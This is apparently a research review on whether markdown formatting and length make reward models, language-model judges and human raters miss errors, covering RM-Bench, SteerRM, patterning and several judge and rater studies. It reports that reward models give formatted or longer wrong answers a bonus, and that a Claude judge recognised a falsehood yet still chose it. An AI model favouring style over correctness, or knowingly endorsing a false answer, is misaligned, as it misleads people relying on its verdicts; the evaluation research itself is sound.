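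A formatting bonus does more damage when a reward model is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Skywork's model had a smaller bonus in code than in chat (about 1.0 in log-odds, compared with 1.8), but it scored even lower on Hard. Its 57% on Normal shows that it could barely distinguish working code from faulty code, so a modest bonus was enough to make it choose the wrong answer in most Hard comparisons. If a reward model would miss most errors even in plain text, formatting can hide few more.

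Another result from Liu and colleagues suggests that many errors go unnoticed even without markdown. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward gives an answer separate scores for correctness and verbosity. If the model detected errors but style outweighed them in the total, the correctness score should still separate right answers from wrong ones. When Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for the concise and detailed plain answers, right and wrong answers separated clearly only in safety. They overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

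To find out whether markdown makes this worse, researchers would need to compare two of the Normal cells in the crossed design, one where both answers are plain and one where both use markdown. Liu and colleagues show all nine cells for one reward model in chat as an example, but their score tables give only the averages. They have released the answers and the code, so anyone with a reward model can calculate the missing cells. With 529 maths questions in each cell, researchers could detect a fall of about eight percentage points from 66% with the usual 80% power, and a smaller fall if they paired the results by question, since both cells contain the same questions.

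### Length and markdown change together

Even those two cells would not isolate markdown, because the markdown answers are also longer. RM-Bench's average lengths, in tokens, are:

| Domain | Right and wrong, concise | Right and wrong, detailed plain | Right and wrong, detailed markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 and 40 | 351 and 406 | 423 and 489 |
| Mathematics | 319 and 321 | 500 and 504 | 720 and 720 |
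| Code | 503 and 488 | 628 and 623 | 664 and 658 |

Length probably influences the Easy and Hard scores more than formatting does. Two of the three Hard cells pair a concise right answer with a detailed wrong one, and one of those two contains no markdown. In chat, the concise answers are about 40 tokens long and the detailed ones more than 400. Excluding safety, Skywork's model also has its largest bonus in chat, where the styles differ most in length, and its smallest in code, where they differ least. Three domains are too few to prove anything, but a preference for length would produce this order.

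Choosing the long answer can be reasonable, because a detailed explanation with one wrong term may be more useful than a single correct sentence. RM-Bench counts that choice as a mistake because it treats correctness as decisive, but the people whose preferences trained the reward model may not have.

The rewriting changed the answers' content as well as their length. In the Schrödinger example, the correct markdown answer describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison. The plain version omits all of them, although GPT-4o was supposed to leave the content unchanged. In one of the code examples, the wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function and falsely claims that it rounds halves away from zero. Both detailed versions contain this claim. The concise version includes only the faulty code, which gives a reward model less evidence of the same error.

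In Chat, the detailed wrong answers are also about 16% longer than the detailed right ones, while the concise answers are equal in length. A reward model that scores longer answers higher will therefore choose some wrong answers because of their length in the two detailed Normal cells, but not in the concise one. Comparing the markdown cell with the concise cell could make it look as if markdown hid these errors. Comparing it with the detailed plain cell is safer, because both have the same length imbalance.

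The number of chat questions is unclear. Liu and colleagues give it as 183 in the text and 129 in their table of statistics, but their printed chat scores fit only the larger number. Each score is a share of three comparisons per question. A score of 33.88%, for example, is 186 out of 549 (3 × 183), and no whole number out of 387 (3 × 129) gives that percentage. Wang and colleagues, who used the benchmark in 2026, count 129. Later chat scores may therefore rest on fewer questions than the original ones, and small differences between them mean little. The maths figures also seem inconsistent, because Liu and colleagues describe starting with 447 problems and ending with 529 pairs. If some problems supplied several pairs, the maths results are less precise than they would be with 529 separate questions.

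### What happens when researchers remove the bonus?

Researchers can also switch off the mechanism in the reward model that gives markdown a bonus. If that mechanism also hides errors from the model, switching it off should make the model better at comparing two markdown answers. If it only adds the bonus, accuracy should fall on Easy, rise on Hard and not change on Normal.

SteerRM, the method of Sun and colleagues, targets markdown specifically. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown, each with a copy that kept the words but dropped the formatting marks. A program checked that no marks remained, and the researchers read 50 pairs to check that the content matched. These pairs isolate formatting much better than RM-Bench's own rewrites do.

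Sun and colleagues ran both versions through a reward model and compared its internal activity using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Individual features often respond to something recognisable, and one that they found responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. They chose the ten features whose activity rose most strongly and consistently with markdown, and set these to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer, which required no retraining.

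Wang and colleagues used patterning, which changes the training data instead. They trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 of Skywork's preference pairs. They then made many slightly different versions of it by adding random noise to further training steps while keeping the model close to where it started. For each version, they recorded the loss (how badly it predicts the labels) on the training pairs and on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. If the versions that do well on a training pair also tend to do well on Hard, giving that pair more weight in training should improve performance on Hard.

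They call this relationship a susceptibility and define it as

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where φ is the loss on one group of RM-Bench comparisons, ℓ is the loss on one training pair, L is the average loss over all the pairs, and Cov is the covariance across the versions of the model. A negative χ means that more weight on the pair should reduce the loss on that group. Wang and colleagues set a target of higher loss on Easy and lower loss on Normal and Hard, and solved for the smallest overall change in the weights that should achieve it. Then they trained the reward model again with the new weights. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

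A deliberately worse Easy score may seem an odd goal, but part of the original score came from style rather than from recognising the right answer. The results of the two corrections were:

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 → 86.4 (−5.5) | 73.8 → 73.6 (−0.2) | 33.9 → 44.2 (+10.3) |
| SteerRM, average change over six models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
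| Patterning on Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 (−14.0) | 70.6 → 69.1 (−1.5) | 42.4 → 56.6 (+14.2) |
| Patterning on Gemma 2 9B, chat only | 90.5 → 65.5 (−25.0) | 73.2 → 74.3 (+1.1) | 29.9 → 65.9 (+36.0) |

In log-odds, patterning reduced the bonus from about 1.1 to 0.4 and left Normal accuracy nearly unchanged. In the chat results, which concern factual errors, the reward model became as accurate on Hard as on Easy, so the bonus had disappeared, but its accuracy at comparing answers in the same style barely changed.

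Most of the small overall fall in Normal came from safety. The average change over chat, mathematics and code was −0.1 points, but accuracy on the harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell by 16.8. Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs very little weight, presumably because they teach the model to prefer longer answers. When the researchers restored the pairs to their usual weight and retrained, the fall shrank to 4.5 points and the Hard gain remained.

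SteerRM's Normal scores matter more for markdown, and they fell slightly in all six models. If suppressing the ten features had raised accuracy on the markdown-against-markdown cell by ten points, the concise and plain cells would have had to lose 6.5 points each for Normal to fall by one point on average. Losses that large seem unlikely for a method that targets markdown, though some loss is expected because a sparse autoencoder never reproduces a model's activity perfectly, even for plain text. But a gain of two or three points in the markdown cell could easily have gone unnoticed.

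Sun and colleagues also took the features they had found in Skywork's reward model and suppressed them in the others. In URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, Easy fell from 83.9% to 72.7% and Hard rose from 53.7% to 67.9%, which removed most of the bonus, while Normal fell by only 1.1 points. In the Tulu model, however, Normal fell by 10.4 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu may use the same features to judge clarity or structure. If so, information about formatting was helping this reward model recognise right answers.

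A higher Hard score does not by itself show that a correction has worked. Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder method, subtracting the average difference in activity between markdown and plain answers. It raised the Hard score of Skywork's model from 47.3% to 81.5%, but Easy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% and Normal from 74.9% to 54.0%. The reward model had switched to scoring the plainer or shorter answer higher and had lost most of its ability to distinguish answers by content.

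Patterning is weaker evidence about markdown than its large effect suggests. The new weights' correlations with bullet points, numbered lists and headings were below 0.08 in size and nearly vanished among pairs of similar length, so Patterning does not seem to have acted on markdown separately from length. Length also explains little. It correlated with the weights more strongly than any other surface feature, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of their variation. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the pairs by length alone, the results were far worse. SteerRM acted on markdown and closed only about 30% of the gap between Easy and Hard, averaged over its six models. That fits the idea that length accounts for much of the bonus, although SteerRM may also have missed some features that respond to markdown.

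Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%, so the reward model had not improved in general. They had looked at RewardBench 2 while choosing their target, so this check isn't fully independent either.

Patterning barely changed the code scores. Easy, Normal and Hard each moved by less than a point, and Hard stayed at 29%. The Normal score was only 53%, so this reward model is a poor test of whether formatting hides bugs.

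Reducing a reward model's response to asterisks and hyphens, or its preference for long answers, might not help it detect errors that it misses for other reasons. For example, if a list makes it harder for the model to connect a faulty step with an earlier premise, the model might still miss the connection after either correction. The steady Normal scores make it unlikely that the bonus itself was hiding many errors, but they don't show that the reward models read markdown as accurately as plain text.

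## Do language model judges overlook errors in formatted answers?

Most language model judges prefer markdown to plain prose when the content is the same. But when three judges in a 2026 study compared a plain correct answer with an elaborately formatted wrong one, they chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time. That test used simple arithmetic, and judges are much less reliable at finding errors in harder material. When they miss an error, their preference for markdown can determine which answer they choose.

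### How strongly do judges prefer markdown?

The 50 pairs that Soumik used to measure the preference cover five subjects, with ten questions in each. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both the markdown and the prose versions. A score of +1 means that a judge always chose markdown, and 0 means that it favoured neither:

| Judge | All subjects | Mathematics | Coding | Factual questions | Following instructions | Creative writing |
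|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

The table covers only ten questions per subject, so small differences mean little. But all five judges favoured markdown in mathematics and factual questions, where answers can contain errors such as a wrong sum or date. GPT-4o is almost neutral overall only because it preferred prose in coding and creative writing.

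The scores measure only preference, because neither version contains an error that the other lacks. Preferring markdown could be sensible if it makes answers easier to read. To test this, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs, picking the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time (63% for one and 50% for the other) and agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, about as often as expected by chance. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

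Soumik concludes that the four judges with high rates have a bias that people don't share. This is tentative, because only two people took part and Soumik was one of them. He estimates a margin of error of 13 percentage points on the 57%, which would still leave Llama's rate only just outside the human range. The two groups also answered different questions, since the people said which version they would rather use, while the models judged which was better.

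The judges with the strongest preference for markdown were not the ones that superficial appeal misled most. Soumik also gave the judges 200 pairs from LLMBar, a public test in which one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which preferred markdown most strongly, chose the better answer most often (83.5%). GPT-4o, which had the weakest preference for markdown, chose it 73.4% of the time, and Llama 66.5%. Five judges are too few to establish a pattern, and superficial appeal in LLMBar can come from something other than formatting.

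### Simple mistakes in professional formatting

To test whether their judges could find errors, Yin and colleagues took 500 arithmetic word problems from MR-GSM8K, a public collection of worked solutions, and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite a wrong and a right solution to each. The wrong solution got a header above every step, a boxed final answer and equations in LaTeX, a typesetting notation used by mathematicians. The right one became plain text. The researchers read 50 of the rewritten examples and confirmed that the content had not changed.

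In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the question is how many fruits he has. The plain solution adds 90 to 200 to get 290 pears, then adds the bananas to get 490 fruits. The formatted solution makes a reasoning error, though its calculations are correct. It also works out that 45% of 200 is 90, but treats 90 as the total number of pears instead of the number of extra pears, and gives 290 as its boxed answer.

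The judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and two models that anyone can download, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Yin and colleagues ran similar tests with other features that might make a wrong answer attractive. The share of correct choices was:

| What the wrong answer had | Type of question | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional formatting | Arithmetic | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
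| Greater length | Arithmetic | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Assertive wording | Common misconceptions | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Fabricated citations | Common misconceptions | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

In the formatting test, Claude chose the wrong answer 12 times out of 500, gpt-oss 24 times and Gemma 44 times. Yin and colleagues report no scores for pairs of plain answers, so we don't know how many of these mistakes the judges would have made without the formatting. Formatting could have lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points for Claude, 4.8 for gpt-oss and 8.8 for Gemma, since accuracy without it could not have exceeded 100%.

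Fabricated citations lowered the judges' scores far more. Claude scored 99.0% on questions from the same collection when the wrong answer was merely assertive, so the misconception questions were not too hard for the judges. When the wrong answer cited an invented study instead, Claude's score fell by 20 points and Gemma's fell to the level of guessing. A surface feature can therefore mislead a judge on questions it can otherwise answer.

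Formatting may seem less misleading than citations only because of the questions, since Yin and colleagues tested formatting only on arithmetic and citations only on misconceptions. A judge can solve a simple arithmetic problem itself and compare its result with the two final numbers, which is easier when one of them is boxed, but it can't calculate whether a phone dies if left charging past 100%, one of the misconceptions. The test of length used similar arithmetic problems, and Gemma made more than twice as many mistakes on it as on the test of formatting. Length probably also influenced reward models more than markdown did.

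Another weakness of the design is that only the wrong answers had professional formatting. A judge that penalizes headers and LaTeX in a simple sum would choose the right answer and appear to have found the error, even if it had missed it.

Invented citations can make model judges less likely to favor an answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested language model judges and typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Adding invented citations to the worse answers raised the typed models' median accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding them to the better answers lowered it to 41%. The typed models therefore favored answers without the citations, as did all five of the 2026 language model judges in the study. The judges of Yin and colleagues, however, seem to have favored answers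 with citations, so the direction of a feature's effect on a judge can't be assumed in advance. To find the direction for formatting, a test would need to include pairs in which the right answer is formatted and the wrong one is plain. Lukassen and colleagues did not vary formatting in any of their twelve tests.

### How a missed error and a preference combine

Soumik's judges usually chose markdown, while Yin and colleagues' judges rarely chose a formatted wrong answer. The two studies used different models as judges, but a single judge could produce both results if its preference for formatting affected its choice only when it had not found an error.

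A simple model illustrates this. Suppose that a judge compares a plain right answer with a formatted wrong one. It finds the error with probability d, and then always chooses the right answer. If it does not find the error, it has no reason to prefer either answer for its content, and it chooses the formatted one with probability m. The probability that it chooses correctly is then

d + (1 − d)(1 − m).

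A bias score of +0.72, like that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, corresponds to an m of 0.86 if the judge never calls a tie. With that preference, the model gives:

| Errors found (d) | Correct choices, wrong answer formatted | Correct choices, both answers plain | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98.3% | 99.0% | 0.7 |
| 90% | 91.4% | 95.0% | 3.6 |
| 70% | 74.2% | 85.0% | 10.8 |
| 40% | 48.4% | 70.0% | 21.6 |
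| None | 14.0% | 50.0% | 36.0 |

The judge in every row has the same preference for markdown and finds errors equally well in both layouts. Yet a judge that finds 90% of the errors loses only 3.6 points, while one that finds 40% does slightly worse than a coin toss. When a judge misses an error, it chooses between the answers by their layout, but the layout did not cause it to miss the error.

In this model, formatting accounts for at most half of a judge's wrong choices. A judge with the strongest possible preference for formatting (m = 1) chooses wrongly whenever it misses the error, and would still choose wrongly in half of those cases if both answers were plain. By this limit, the loss due to formatting on the arithmetic test is at most 1.2 points for Claude, 2.4 for gpt-oss and 4.4 for Gemma.

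Overlooked errors could produce the same scores as a preference for formatting. Suppose a judge has no preference for either layout (m = 0.5) but finds only 82% of errors in formatted answers, compared with 90% in plain ones. It would choose correctly 91% of the time when only the wrong answer is formatted and 95% of the time when both are plain, just like the judge in the second row of the table. Only pairs in which both answers are formatted would distinguish the two, because the judge with the preference would score 95% on them and the judge that overlooks errors would score 91%. To detect that difference with the usual 80% power, researchers would need about 630 pairs with both answers plain and 630 with both formatted, though they might need fewer if they used the same problems for both. The 500 problems in the arithmetic test might therefore have been too few to distinguish the two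 judges, even if the test had included the missing conditions.

The model doesn't cover a judge that finds an error and chooses the wrong answer anyway. Yin and colleagues describe such cases involving fabricated citations. After each verdict, they had the judge review its own decision for bias. One question asked what link Wakefield's paper on autism in the *Lancet* had confirmed, and the false answer said that the paper had documented a link between vaccination and autism. In its review, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed no link, but it still chose the false answer because that answer responded more directly to the question. The question presupposes a link, which encourages this verdict, but Yin and colleagues say that in the cases self-review failed to correct, the judge typically recognised the falsehood and let something else outweigh it.

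### Do warnings and second looks help?

The same study tried three ways of making the judges less susceptible. One was a warning in the prompt, which described formatting bias and told the judge to assess the mathematics and not the presentation. Another was a critique of the verdict by RBD-8B, a model that other researchers had trained to detect bias, after which the judge decided again. In self-critique, the judge wrote that critique itself. The number of wrong choices among the 500 formatting pairs was:

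| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 12 | 24 | 44 |
| Warning about formatting | 16 | 27 | 46 |
| Critique by RBD-8B | 25 | 30 | 57 |
| Self-critique | 8 | 14 | 22 |

The warnings added two to four mistakes per judge, well within the range of chance. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same mathematics and science prompts to their 2026 judges twice, between 0.4% and 2.6% of the verdicts changed, which would be 2 to 13 out of 500.

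Self-critique halved Gemma's mistakes, and a change of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit for Claude is doubtful. Claude's mistakes fell from 12 to 8 when the critique prompt named formatting bias, but rose to 13 when the prompt asked about bias in general.

These results suggest that Gemma's main problem was finding the errors. If it had chosen formatted answers because it preferred formatting, a direct warning might have helped. A warning about citations raised its accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8%, but the warning about formatting had no effect. Self-critique has the judge re-examine the problem step by step, so it may well catch errors it missed before. In the simple model, Gemma could have halved its wrong choices by finding 95% of errors instead of 90%, or by choosing the formatted answer 43% of the time instead of 86% when it found no error. The warning's failure favours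 better error-finding as the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a judge can also ignore a warning.

Soumik tested different prompts on his pairs with identical content. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict lowered the markdown preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. He also tried a longer prompt that added five scoring criteria to this analysis, showing each pair in both orders. This had mixed effects. Gemini's score was 0.74, Llama's fell from 0.40 to 0.35, and Claude's rose to 0.73. Even the better method left a strong preference.

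Weakening a judge's markdown preference did not always make it more accurate. Step-by-step analysis reduced the preference by similar amounts in Gemini and Claude, but on LLMBar it raised only Claude's accuracy, from 74% to 87%, while Gemini's stayed at 83.5%. Soumik recommends either giving all answers the same formatting before judging them or telling the judge to disregard formatting. The first is safer because the judge's preference then cannot favour one answer over the other. However, it would not help a judge that is worse at spotting errors in the chosen format.

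### Harder mistakes

A strong judge is likely to miss few errors in arithmetic word problems. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used harder material, including 500 prompts from RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in three styles and on which many reward models did badly. The paper compared JEV, a typed decision model from TypeSafe, with sixteen other judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

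JEV came within three points of GPT-6 Astra on tasks where a judge could decide by checking the text, for example by comparing an answer with the evidence supplied. It was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where the judge had to work out the verdict. It was 13.5 points behind on the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one.

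Style does not explain all of that gap. Lukassen and colleagues also cite the same study's finding that JEV's accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the rejected answer was more elaborate. If that fall is relative to pairs in matching styles, and if GPT-6 Astra did not benefit from the change of style, JEV was already at least 4.7 points behind when the styles matched, so it was worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones as well as more affected by style. As with the reward models, "more elaborate" in RM-Bench means longer as well as more formatted, so the 8.8 points do not measure the effect of markdown alone.

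JEV's confidence was also a poorer guide to its mistakes when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Li and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong verdict had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. The figure was 84% when the styles matched and 76% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. This drop doesn't by itself show that style hides errors, because the simple model above also predicts it. A judge that finds no error in either of two plain answers will have low confidence in its choice. If one of the answers is elaborate and the judge favors that style, its confidence will be higher, even when that answer is wrong. The judge will therefore be more confident in some of its wrong verdicts without missing any more errors.

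False statements in long prose seem to be even harder for model judges to detect. When Li and colleagues had language models judge passages of free text without a reference to check them against, every model performed close to chance but was still confident. They did not vary the formatting of these passages. If a judge with a strong preference for markdown had to choose between two such texts, it would be near the bottom row of the table above, where the choice depends almost entirely on layout and the judge has little ability to detect errors that formatting could impair.

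Judges do much better at finding broken reasoning in short solutions. Lukassen and colleagues used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clear and one muddled. GPT-4 Turbo then broke the reasoning in the clear answer, so a judge that had preferred it should have switched to the muddled one. After a correction for verdicts that change by chance, the rate at which the 2026 language model judges failed to switch ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, failed in 35% of cases.

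This test addresses hidden reasoning errors more directly than a test using arithmetic answers with different final results, because judges cannot find a faulty step by checking the result if that step leads to the correct number. To study layout, researchers could start with the existing pairs, put both answers in each pair into lists using fixed rules, and see whether judges then switch less often. A failure to switch would still be ambiguous, because a judge may notice the faulty step and prefer the clear answer anyway.

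To resolve that ambiguity, researchers can ask the judge to name the error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) does this for answers that rely on documents that have since been replaced. The judge gives a verdict and lists its findings, naming a document for each and choosing one reason from a fixed set, such as "replaced", "not applicable" or "content error". The researchers credit it with catching the fault only if it names the right document and says that it was replaced. They also record false alarms on correct answers, both for "replaced" findings and for findings of any kind.

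A judge's explanation may not reveal whether layout swayed its choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers, such as the dates 1950 and 2025, and then swapped them. Swapping the dates on pieces of creative writing changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first piece by 71 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. Judges that choose an answer because it is formatted as a list may likewise leave the formatting out of their explanations, so researchers have to vary the layout to measure its effect.

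## Do human raters overlook errors in formatted answers?

None of the studies reviewed here showed people the same wrong answer with and without markdown and recorded whether they noticed the mistake. Soumik and his volunteer compared the two layouts, but only to choose which version they would rather use. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that changed something else about an answer, such as its tone, its length, the website around it or the accompanying explanation. People missed many errors in these experiments, and several of the changes made them trust wrong answers more. The one purely visual change made little difference, but the texts in that experiment contained no major errors.

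### Assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues came closest to measuring missed errors when they varied how assertive answers sounded. They told language models to write either cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar, or with authority, as if they knew it well. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, who did not see the instructions, marked factual errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves. Leaving out refusals, the share of answers with a factual error was:

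| Instruction to the model | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

(Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

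The crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many. Even if all the crowdworkers' reports were correct, they caught only about 57% of the errors in the cautious answers and 9% of those in the assertive answers.

The effort of looking up facts does not fully explain this. The crowdworkers also marked answers that misrepresented the request, for example by changing a detail of an article that the model was supposed to summarise. They only had to compare two texts on the screen to find these errors, but the gap between their reports and the researchers' still grew from 6.0 points for cautious answers to 16.7 for assertive ones.

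The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the researchers checked few answers of each kind. The 300 examples were spread over five instructions, so each instruction had about 60 before refusals were removed. The percentages in the table are consistent with 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The difference between the two factual gaps, about 17 points, therefore has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. An assertive tone probably made crowdworkers report too few errors, but the effect could be much smaller or larger than the one in the table.

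It is also unclear whether the crowdworkers lost sensitivity or became more lenient. Two invented groups of crowdworkers would both produce the published rates of 7.1% and 2.2%:

| Group | Tone | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes more lenient | Cautious | 35% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Becomes more lenient | Assertive | 8% | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| Loses sensitivity | Cautious | 43% | 2.0% | 1.9 |
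| Loses sensitivity | Assertive | 3% | 2.0% | 0.1 |

Hosking and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could match the crowdworkers' marks to the checked answers and calculate the real detection and false-alarm rates. But the estimates would be very rough, because there were only 6 wrong answers in one tone and 14 in the other.

Formatting may have unintentionally influenced this experiment. Hosking and colleagues print several answers to the question of how to make sloe gin. Both models they quote used lists when told to be assertive and ordinary paragraphs when told to be cautious, and one of the cautious answers gave a recipe for a different drink. The instructions about tone clearly changed the format and content of these answers too, though two models answering one question show little about the other answers. If assertive answers contained more lists throughout the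 experiment, some of the effect could come from formatting.

Complex language did not have the same effect as assertive language. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although Hosking and colleagues had expected that long words and technical terms might make an answer seem more trustworthy. The researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers, so the gap between their count and the crowdworkers' was smaller. A feature that makes an answer look expert does not always make people miss more of its errors, so markdown may or may not have that effect.

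### Short answers and clumsy English

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) put known errors into answers and compared how people rated them. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some answers were correct, some contained minor factual errors such as invented names or wrong numbers, and some contained major ones. Others were factually correct but had an English learner's spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind of answer had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. The researchers read all the answers and edited those that did not fit the instructions.

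A reader could spot most of the major errors without doing any research. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

The raters saw two answers to a question side by side and chose the better one or called a tie. The 377 crowdworkers, from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, judged 5,280 pairs. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts judged 200 of the same pairs. They had master's degrees from English-speaking countries, but not necessarily any special knowledge of the topics. GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged the answers too.

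Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. If two answers have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected score of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. The ratings were:

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
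|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
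| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Crowdworkers barely penalised major factual errors. Based on their ratings, the correct long answer has an expected score of only 59% against a long answer with several major errors, and that wrong answer has an expected score of 58% against a short correct one.

The experts judged very differently. Their ratings imply an 83% chance that the correct long answer is preferred to the one with major errors, and a 69% chance that the short correct answer is. Wu and Aji summarise their results as showing that judges favoured answers with factual errors over short or ungrammatical ones, but for the experts this holds only when the answer had a single minor error. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so small differences between their ratings mean little.

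In these overall votes, crowdworkers may have seen errors and forgiven them because the answer was more detailed. Wu and Aji found cases in which GPT-4's explanations identified the major errors in the longer answer, but GPT-4 still preferred it.

Wu and Aji ran the comparisons again and asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, the crowdworkers gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955. That gives the correct answers an expected score of 51%, where 50% would mean no preference. A preference for some other quality can't easily explain this, since both kinds of answer were short and the question was about accuracy. Most of the crowdworkers must have missed the errors or not looked for them.

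Length affected the same accuracy ratings far more than errors did. Long answers with no factual errors scored 1056, while short ones with none scored 963. The gap was even larger among experts, at 1180 to 1040. Some raters may have taken "accurate" to mean "complete", but the result still shows that accuracy ratings can depend on features unrelated to errors. If a study of markdown asked raters only how accurate an answer was, researchers could mistake such an effect for missed errors. Asking raters to mark each error would avoid this.

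### The same text in a different interface

Both of those experiments changed the words along with the style, but Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, kept the words fixed and changed how they were presented. They randomly assigned 606 people to see short texts in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or as raw text with no recognisable website around it. Each person read four texts, two from Wikipedia and two written by ChatGPT, about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. After answering comprehension questions about each text, participants rated its credibility on eleven items.

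The three interfaces received similar credibility ratings. The study had enough participants to detect a small effect, so a large one is unlikely. People also rated ChatGPT's text as clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's, but not as more competent or trustworthy.

The researchers had checked ChatGPT's texts and found no major mistakes, so the experiment compared interfaces only on correct answers, with no matching set of wrong ones. Participants did not find the correct texts more credible in a familiar interface, which is evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people more lenient in general. But the experiment would not detect an interface that made false statements harder to notice without changing the ratings of true ones.

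It also put the text in a ChatGPT window without changing the text's structure. Breaking a paragraph into bullet points changes where sentences begin, which words stand out and how easily a reader can skim, so a null result for the window is weak evidence about the effect of bullet points.

### Explanations, sources and conversation

Two more recent experiments tested people as users looking for an answer instead of as raters. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance, varying whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether the response included links to sources. Each participant saw every combination.

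Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones, though explanations increased reliance on right answers more.

In signal detection terms, relying on a wrong answer is a miss and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. Explanations led to more misses and fewer false alarms, which is consistent with a shift toward leniency. Sources reduced both, which is consistent with greater sensitivity. Explanations may also have changed sensitivity, but we can't tell from the direction of the two effects alone.

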